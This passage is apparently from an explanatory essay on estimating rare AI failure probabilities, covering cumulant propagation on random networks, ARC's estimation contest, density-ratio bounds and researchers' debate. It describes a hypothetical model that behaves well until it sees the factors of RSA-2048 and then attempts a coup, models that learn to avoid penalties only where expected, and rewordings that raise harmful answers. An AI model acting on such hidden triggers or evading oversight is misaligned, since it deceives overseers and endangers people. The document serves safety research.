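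The method suits these networks because most higher-order cumulants shrink as the layers get wider. Wu and colleagues separately handle the exceptions, in which the same neuron appears repeatedly, such as a neuron's variance. When they left out this step and a related correction, the error no longer fell as the layers got wider.

For a fixed depth and a strict enough error target, the method provably matches sampling's error in less time, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't cover the ReLU networks used in the experiments.

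With four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of the method usually had 10 to 100 times less squared error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports that, in some cases, the method reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. The advantage was around a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but with eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons are based on operation counts. The method often took longer to run than sampling, which Wu and colleagues attribute largely to unoptimised code.

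They also tested rare events by replacing the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3, so the average output is a probability. Across 205 random networks, they compared cumulant propagation at K = 3 with sampling that used similar compute, which allowed N = 5,695 samples. Naive sampling becomes worse than always answering zero once the probability falls below 1/N, here about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 × 10⁻⁶. It beat every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below 1/N, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Below that, no method did much better than always answering zero.

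One alternative fitted a bell curve to sampled values, much like Wu and Hilton's Gaussian Logit Difference. Calculating the mean and variance from the weights instead of from samples made little difference, so most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Another estimated the third cumulant from samples, which helped, but cumulant propagation calculated it more accurately.

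### Training on the estimate

Cumulant propagation produces a differentiable estimate, so gradient descent can lower it directly. Wu and colleagues tried this in a small distillation experiment, in which one network learns to copy another. The teacher was a random network with four hidden layers of width 16, and the student had four hidden layers of width 8. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs.

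To estimate this loss without samples, the researchers treated teacher and student as one larger network that receives the same input twice. They used covariance propagation to get the means, variances and covariances of the outputs, and calculated the average squared difference from these. They ran 256 gradient steps and compared the result with ordinary training, which could use 36 samples per step with similar compute.

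The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that their accuracy guarantees apply to random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. The second is that the mechanistic estimate has a consistent bias, which can push training in the wrong direction at every step, whereas sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel out.

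The loss in this experiment was an ordinary average over all inputs and involved no rare failure. The experiment shows that a network can learn from a mechanistic estimate, but it does not test training against failures that sampling would miss, which is the main reason to want such an estimate.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Unlike sampling error, the method's error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. If so, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width could raise the squared error at K = 3 by a factor of 8³, or 512.

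The Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a public contest in May 2026 to encourage better methods. Contestants submit an algorithm that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed budget of operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but the organisers said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

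The first results fitted this expectation, but those on deeper networks did not. In the warm-up round, which used networks with 8 hidden layers, the leading entries seemed to combine third-order cumulant propagation with small trained networks. Phase 1 used 32 layers, and the best methods then tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

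*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of public write-ups, reports that the advantage of third-order propagation fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method was also unstable. Some contestants improved on the method by combining it with sampling. One used it to calculate average activations at the sixth layer and corrected the sampled results accordingly, which reduced the error by a factor of 2.4. The survey is unofficial, and its compiler used a language model to digest the write-ups. It may also miss the best techniques, because the highest-scoring teams published nothing.

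For Phase 2, which accepts entries until 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. The networks are now 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, so L/n is 1/64, the same as for the four-layer networks in the paper. AIcrowd still expects depth to be a challenge. The contest scores only average outputs, so even a clear win for mechanistic methods would not show that they can estimate rare failures in deep networks.

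### From random networks to trained ones

The estimator can justifiably drop the higher-order cumulants when the weights are random, but training can make particular ones large, and a rare failure might depend on those. The Alignment Research Center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the estimator each time training updates the weights, perhaps with "advice" that indicates which higher-order cumulants to track.

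In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, on the easiest version of this problem, in which the network has a single, very wide hidden layer and training changes only the second set of weights. It did not expect cumulant propagation to work even in this case. Transformers are harder because they also have attention, which multiplies activations together, and they apply the same weights to every token, which creates correlations that a random multilayer perceptron lacks.

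### From Gaussian inputs to prompts

These experiments also used the simplest possible D, a Gaussian. It has a short exact description, but a developer usually has only example prompts. Wu and colleagues list distributions available only through samples as a key open challenge.

One could calculate the cumulants of a large collection of prompts and propagate those, but rare groups barely affect the low-order cumulants. Suppose that, along some direction, ordinary prompts follow a standard bell curve, and a group with mass 10⁻⁸ lies ten standard deviations away. The group adds only one part in a million to the variance. Its contribution to the average of the k-th power is 10⁻⁸ · 10ᵏ, which stays below that of the ordinary prompts until about k = 12. The experiments stopped at K = 4. A developer could describe such a group separately and give it its own term in the estimate, but would need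 to know which groups matter.

The alternative, described in the section on red teams, is to treat a prompt generator and the model as one network that receives random noise. This makes the question mathematically precise. Matolcsi, who worked on the Center's original essay about tail risk, objects that it only moves the difficulty. The generator has to learn from real data, so the estimator must also account for why the generator writes what it does. The estimator could use much of its capacity on the causes of human writing, which the model under test never needed to learn.

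One reply is that explaining the generator need not take much extra work. If researchers can explain any network during training with little extra work, they can do the same for the generator, which they had to train anyway. The stronger version of the matching sampling principle would support this, since it applies to every training procedure. Matolcsi accepted that explaining the generator is not a separate problem from explaining the model, but maintained that a formal D only postpones the problem, because researchers must eventually explain a network that learned from real data. The same difficulty is present from the start in pre-training, where a model's success depends on a collection of real text that no formula defines.

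Matolcsi also doubts that a formal input distribution D can cover an AI agent that searches the web or talks to people. The agent's next input depends on how the outside world responds, so a developer would need a generator for those responses too.

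## When a low probability on one distribution holds on another

Every estimator described so far measures failures under D, but users send prompts from P. A developer who has cut R(D) to 10⁻¹² still needs a reason to believe that R(P) is low too. A simple inequality bounds R(P) in terms of R(D), but the bound gets looser as the failing prompts become more likely under P relative to D.

### The density-ratio bound

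Start with a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. R(P) is then the total probability that P gives to the failure set F. Multiplying and dividing by D(x) gives

R(P) = Σ P(x) = Σ [P(x)/D(x)] · D(x),

where both sums run over F. The fraction P(x)/D(x) is the density ratio. If ρ is its largest value on F, replacing every ratio with ρ can only increase the sum, so

R(P) ≤ ρ · R(D).

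Wu and Hilton use the same rearrangement for importance sampling. Here P is the distribution of interest, and D plays the role of the proposal distribution.

The table shows what the bound allows when R(D) is 10⁻¹² and the model receives a billion (10⁹) prompts.

| Largest ratio on F | Highest possible R(P) | Most failures to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |

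The bound uses the true R(D), so any error in the estimate carries over. If the estimate of 10⁻¹² is a thousand times too low, the bound in the second row is 100 failures instead of 0.1. An estimate of exactly zero doesn't rule out failures, because importance sampling often returns zero when it has simply found no failures.

### Which prompts the ratio depends on

Prompts on which the model never fails have no effect on the bound. D might contain recipe requests a million times less often than P does, but ρ can still be 2 if the model handles all of them safely. However, a developer who needs these estimators does not know F, so they have to use the largest ratio over all prompts except those that other evidence shows are safe.

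This can be very pessimistic. The exact relation is

R(P) = R(D) × (average density ratio among failures drawn from D).

Suppose that 99 per cent of the failures under D have a ratio of 0.5 and the other 1 per cent have a ratio of 1,000. The average ratio is about 10.5, but the bound uses 1,000, so it is about 95 times too high.

Training can remove this slack. A penalty on R(D) rewards removing the larger group first. Doing so makes R(D) a hundred times lower but R(P) only about 5 per cent lower, which raises the average ratio to 1,000. The failures that remain after training with a penalty are likely to be the ones that D underweights, so a ratio measured before training poorly predicts the ratio afterwards.

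If the model samples its replies, almost every prompt has some chance of failing, so the largest ratio must be taken over almost all prompts. The exact relation still holds if the average weights each prompt by its failure probability.

Where D gives a failing prompt no probability, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. A more forgiving version splits the failing prompts at some ratio t:

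R(P) ≤ t · R(D) + (share of P's prompts with a ratio above t).

With t = 100 and the same billion prompts, the first term allows 0.1 failures. To keep the second term equally small, prompts with a ratio above 100 must make up less than one in ten billion of P. To establish this with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 30 billion logged prompts, all with ratios of 100 or less. The developer would also have to calculate P(x) for each prompt, but real traffic is a set of examples with no formula for their probabilities.

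### What each choice of D requires

The bound is simpler for a group of prompts G. When prompts are sampled from D conditional on being in G, the model's failure rate is at most R(D)/D(G). So if D gives G little probability, R(D) must be very low for the bound to guarantee anything about G.

Suppose an attack that puts a five-token phrase into an otherwise realistic 100-token prompt grows to one in 10,000 prompts, or 100,000 out of a billion. To expect at most 0.1 failures from those 100,000, the developer needs a failure rate of at most one in a million on them. The table gives the R(D) that would guarantee this rate, provided that users spread the attack over its possible prompts in the same proportions as D. The masses for past traffic and the red team are assumptions, and the other two come from the earlier comparison of noisy and uniform prompts.

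| Penalised distribution | Mass of the attack under D | Density ratio | R(D) needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team that sometimes tries the attack | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 10⁻¹² |
| Past traffic that already contains it | 10⁻⁹ | 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Noisy training data | 9 × 10⁻³³ | 10²⁸ | 9 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| Uniform over all tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶⁰ | 2 × 10⁴⁵⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶⁶ |

Past traffic has a ratio of 1, the best of any choice, as long as nothing changes, but its ratio is infinite for an attack missing from the log. The red team does best here because it anticipated the attack. It would do worse than past traffic on ordinary requests because it rarely writes them. The two wide distributions cover every version of the attack but require values of R(D) far below any that anyone has measured.

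A developer can calculate the lowest possible price of coverage. List the deployment distributions that seem possible, and let m(x) be the highest probability that any of them gives to prompt x. If S is the sum of m(x) over all prompts, then

D(x) = m(x)/S

keeps the density ratio at or below S for every distribution on the list. No other D has a lower maximum. If all the ratios are at most ρ, then D(x) is at least m(x)/ρ for every x, and adding these up gives 1 ≥ S/ρ.

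Two forecasts that share 80 per cent of their probability give S = 1.2, so one D can cover both with little loss. Ten forecasts with no prompts in common give S = 10. If any distribution over 100-token prompts is possible, m(x) is 1 for every prompt, and S is the number of such prompts, about 2 × 10⁴⁶⁸ with Wu and Hilton's vocabulary. The best D is then uniform, but by this standard a uniform D is the right choice only for a developer who knows nothing about the prompts to come.

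### Mixing several distributions

The practical way to cover several possibilities is a mixture, which draws each prompt from one of several component distributions:

D(x) = w₁ · D₁(x) + w₂ · D₂(x) + …,

where the weights add up to 1. D(x) is at least wᵢ · Dᵢ(x), so the ratio Dᵢ(x)/D(x) never exceeds 1/wᵢ, and

R(Dᵢ) ≤ R(D)/wᵢ.

For example, a developer could draw 60 per cent of prompts from past traffic, 30 per cent from a red team's generator and 10 per cent from Hilton's randomised articles about 2032. If R(D) is 10⁻¹², the failure probability on the articles alone is at most 10⁻¹¹. Over a billion such articles, the developer should expect at most 0.01 failures.

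Real prompts will not match a component of the mixture exactly, so the ratio between deployment and the component is multiplied by the ratio between the component and the mixture. If the red team's generator makes up 30% of the mixture, and failing prompts are up to 100 times likelier in deployment than under that generator, they are up to 333 times likelier in deployment than under the mixture. A mixture covers a new kind of prompt well only if one of its components does.

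The failure probability of a mixture is the weighted sum of its components' failure probabilities. A developer can therefore estimate each component's failure probability separately, with whichever estimator suits it. This avoids the factor of 1/wᵢ that appears when the mixture's failure probability is used to bound that of a component with weight wᵢ. The weights still matter in training, where they determine how much a failure in one component counts relative to a failure in another.

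### An attacker chooses the ratio

Someone who knows a failing prompt can send nothing else. In the extreme case, P is D restricted to the failure set. The density ratio is then 1/R(D) on every failing prompt, so the bound becomes

R(P) ≤ [1/R(D)] · R(D) = 1,

which is true of any probability. Lowering R(D) from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁰ raises the ratio by the same factor and leaves the bound at 1. The lower figure does make the first failing prompt harder to find by sampling from D, but it gives no protection once somebody has found one and published it.

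Even a small shift in traffic can cause many failures. If one prompt in a thousand is a copy of the failing prompt and the rest follow D exactly, the model fails a million times in a billion prompts. P and D still agree on 99.9 per cent of their probability, so the danger may not show up at all in a general measure of how similar two distributions are. Wu and Hilton also single out shifts that an adversary chooses. To stop such an adversary, the failure set must be empty, not just small.

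### How far safety training carries over in practice

The bound describes the worst case, where the model's failures are concentrated on prompts that have low probability under D. Training might do better, since a model that learns to refuse a request in one form may also refuse it in others. Evidence from 2026 suggests that refusals generalize unevenly in this way.

Hu and colleagues' past-tense requests and Angell and colleagues' rewordings both show that a low probability of failure on one distribution may not hold on another. In the example given earlier, rewording a request made Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer about 200,000 times higher. If D contained only the original wordings, it would give the rewording zero probability, so the bound would still be correct but would not cover the rewording. This was the worst of 25 rewordings, though, so safety training carries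 over better to a typical rewording than to this one.

Results on OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts were barely better than chance at predicting whether real misbehaviour would rise or fall, so an improvement on those prompts was almost no evidence of an improvement in use. The same problem could affect anyone who uses red-team prompts as D and reports only the change in R(D).

These results come from models with ordinary safety training and mostly concern failures common enough to observe. None of the experiments lowered an estimated probability under one distribution and then measured a very rare failure under another. The results are a reason to doubt that a penalty on rare outputs would automatically carry over to another distribution, but they do not measure how much of its effect would.

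In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano argues that penalising bad behaviour could produce a model that still pursues reward and tries harder to avoid the penalty. Generalisation could then fail systematically, because the model would behave well wherever it expected a penalty, and its failures would be concentrated in situations that D leaves out. Christiano thinks the evidence of the last few years has made this outcome look more likely.

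Christiano contrasts two responses. Most research adjusts the training process in the hope that good behaviour on the training distribution will extend beyond it. The Alignment Research Center wants a loss that directly measures performance under conditions nobody can sample in the lab. He concedes that this requires learned hypotheses about the real world, which must also generalise.

### An input that the designers cannot generate

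The hardest case for any D is a model that waits for an input that it expects but its designers cannot produce. The standard example, which Matolcsi attributes to Christiano, uses the factors of RSA-2048. In Matolcsi's version, the model behaves well until it sees the factors and then attempts a coup. No one can find the factors at present, but someone probably will one day, and the model will recognise them because it is easy to check that two numbers multiply to RSA-2048.

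Adding random guesses to the prompts in D does not help. RSA-2048 should be the product of two primes of about 1,024 bits each, and there are roughly 10³⁰⁵ primes of that length. If every prompt in D contained a random one of these primes, the chance that a prompt included a correct factor would be about 10⁻³⁰⁵. If a correct factor later appears in one real prompt in a million, the density ratio is about 10²⁹⁹.

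Matolcsi concludes that even a perfect estimator would give an astronomically low probability, and that the training signal would be "lost in the noise". If accidental catastrophes had a probability of only 10⁻⁴⁰, the figure the Alignment Research Center calculated for 20 independent features all being active at once, the planned coup would still contribute just one part in 10²⁶⁵ to the total. The Center's argument that a deceptive model should have a much higher failure probability than a benign one does not hold here, because this model always detects correctly whether the trigger is present.

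Making D a mixture can keep the density ratio small. The condition "the prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048" is short and precise, so a developer can define a distribution over prompts that satisfy it and give that distribution a weight of 0.01 in D. The density ratio for those prompts then falls to 100 or less, and the model's failure probability under D is about 0.01. However, the developer has to think of the condition, and the estimator must predict how the model behaves on prompts that nobody can write.

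### Using everything that the model or its training process has learned

The Alignment Research Center hopes to include in D a component that represents the prompts the model itself expects, which would remove the need to guess the condition. A model has little reason to wait for the factors of RSA-2048 unless it thinks they may well appear. If it expects them in one prompt in a million and the component has a weight of 0.01, they have a mass of at least 10⁻⁸ under D. This is nearly 300 orders of magnitude larger than random guessing would give.

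The Center uses an analogy from logic to explain why this might be possible. A 3-CNF formula is a list of clauses. Each clause has three conditions, each requiring a particular variable to be true or to be false, and the clause is true if at least one condition is met. In the analogy, a model acts catastrophically whenever its input makes every clause of one particular formula true. Even approximating the share of inputs that do this is generally infeasible.

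If someone chose the formula at random, we can still reasonably guess the probability that a random input satisfies it. A random input satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8. For 200 clauses, treating them as independent gives (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². This is the correct average over randomly chosen formulas, though the probability for any particular formula may differ.

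Structure in the formula can change the answer. If one variable appears in 20 of the clauses and is never negated, considering its two values separately raises the estimate to about 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹, seven times the first one. The first estimate could be much further off for a formula designed to be easy to satisfy. If every clause contains at least one of 20 chosen variables without negation, setting all 20 to true satisfies the whole formula. That happens on at least about one random input in a million, which is about 400,000 times the first estimate.

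The designer of such a formula knows why the first estimate is wrong. The Alignment Research Center argues similarly that, because training selected a network's weights, at least one process as efficient as training has the information needed for a better estimate. The Center therefore wants to build its explanation in parallel with training. In *Competing with sampling*, the explaining algorithm receives the training run's random seed, so it has the same starting weights and random choices of training data.

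The explaining algorithm needs to follow training because the finished weights might conceal their structure. *A Mike's-Eye View* points to indistinguishability obfuscation, which most cryptographers believe is possible. It scrambles a program so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. An algorithm that followed training throughout might be able to record the test for the RSA-2048 factors as it formed.

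These arguments suggest that the information exists somewhere, but they do not provide a method for extracting it. An observer could have access to every training step and still be unable to tell which steps matter.

### What it means for a model to know something

Matolcsi, who spent over a year at the Center, finds the standard unclear. On one reading, what the model "knows" includes probabilities that training has built into its weights, even if the model never represents them explicitly. Colleagues sometimes spoke of what "SGD knows", referring to stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Matolcsi tried hard to understand this idea but still cannot explain what SGD would "know" about the chance that a long reply ends with a particular threat.

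On the other reading, a scheming model estimates the probability of its signal when it makes its plans. Extracting that estimate would be very useful, but Matolcsi sees this as the existing problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal information it has reason to hide. The estimate is present in the single run where the model makes its plan, so carrying a distribution of inputs through the network does not seem to help find it.

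In a discussion of Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a defender of the approach replied that gradient descent already determines, in effect, which facts a model memorises and which it derives from others. For example, a network memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack", but may derive the fall of an apple from something more general. An explanation that follows the same process should never treat "the model acts deceptively" as a basic fact, because the model derives its deception from other facts. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because gradient descent only needs to make the model perform well, whereas the explanation must also reliably account for scheming, which may not improve performance.

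In 2026, a researcher who had returned to the Center narrowed the claim in a longer reply. The researcher argued that everything purely computational should have an explanation, and that only facts about the outside data, which should be as simple as possible, may be accepted without one. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to represent, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it could not count as a simple fact about the data.

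### Real prompts and constructed ones

*A Mike's-Eye View* proposes learning about inputs from samples but analysing the model mechanistically, which also affects the choice of D. The reason is that training may have optimised the model to look good, or even to fool people, while nothing has optimised the data in that way. For example, suppose inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean near 0, and the model fails on inputs above 6. A sample of 10,000 inputs gives the mean to within about 0.01, which determines the failure probability of 10⁻⁹ to within about 6 per cent. Counting failures would take nearly 300 billion inputs to reach the same precision.

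The saving depends on the bell curve remaining accurate far beyond the sampled inputs and on the mean not changing. If the mean later rises by 1, the failure probability becomes 290 times as high. The density ratio is 245 at the threshold and rises without limit beyond it, so the simple bound gives no guarantee even for this modest shift.

Matolcsi's main objection to estimates on real traffic was that the correlations that matter come from people and may not be represented in the model. According to the 2026 reply, researchers can learn such facts from the data, and if they learn everything needed to predict the model's loss, they should capture at least what the model could have learned. That may work for common patterns, but a correlation among very rare prompts hardly affects the loss, so the reply gives little reason to expect accurate forecasts of odd, accidental misbehaviour.

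Constructed distributions do not have to match real traffic, and Matolcsi thinks using them to train a model could be promising. But someone still has to describe a complicated distribution in which every prompt is realistic, and foresee that the model might misbehave on it without being able to name a prompt that would make it fail. Hilton's randomised details help with foreseeing such failures, but most of the articles would be unrealistic.

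A researcher at the Center who replied to Matolcsi said the loss of small estimates in the noise was one of the objections that worried them most. They first hoped to postpone the question of real data, then agreed that no realistic application could avoid it. The only exception they found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined distribution, which they did not consider especially compelling. The experiments on random networks all use formal distributions, so even if they succeeded completely, the link to P would remain unsolved.

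### Does the method work at all?

Matolcsi's greatest worry is more basic: there are few results to support low probability estimation. In 2025, the only ones Matolcsi could cite in the essay were Wu and Hilton's experiments, in which the method inspired by the Center's ideas performed worse than importance sampling, and a theorem about a toy setting. Matolcsi did most of the work on the theorem but still thought its discussion section should make readers doubt that it applies to anything real.

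The evidence has improved somewhat since then. Parulekar and Liu found that the ranking reverses when nobody corrects the estimates with known answers. Wilson Wu and colleagues outperformed sampling on wide random networks. Neither result involves a distribution shift or inputs the researchers could not generate. Christiano says the Center cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of very small ones, would be a huge milestone.

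Christiano's replies to commenters also suggest a way to use an estimator without guessing the trigger in advance. An operator could estimate, for the model's current situation, how likely an investigation would be to find that something had gone badly wrong. Christiano expects this estimate to jump when a model starts trying to take over. For the RSA-2048 model, the factors would by then be in the prompt, so D would not need to contain them beforehand. Matolcsi similarly says that mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual reasons behind an output, does not have the missing-signal problem.

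This would replace the density-ratio problem with others. The estimator would have to run during deployment, fast enough to stop the action, while the Center's original example assumed that checking every output would take too many resources. Christiano adds that it would miss a takeover that left no evidence for investigators to notice. He gives the Center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include explaining models trained on real data and answering questions about their behaviour that no feasible amount of sampling could settle.
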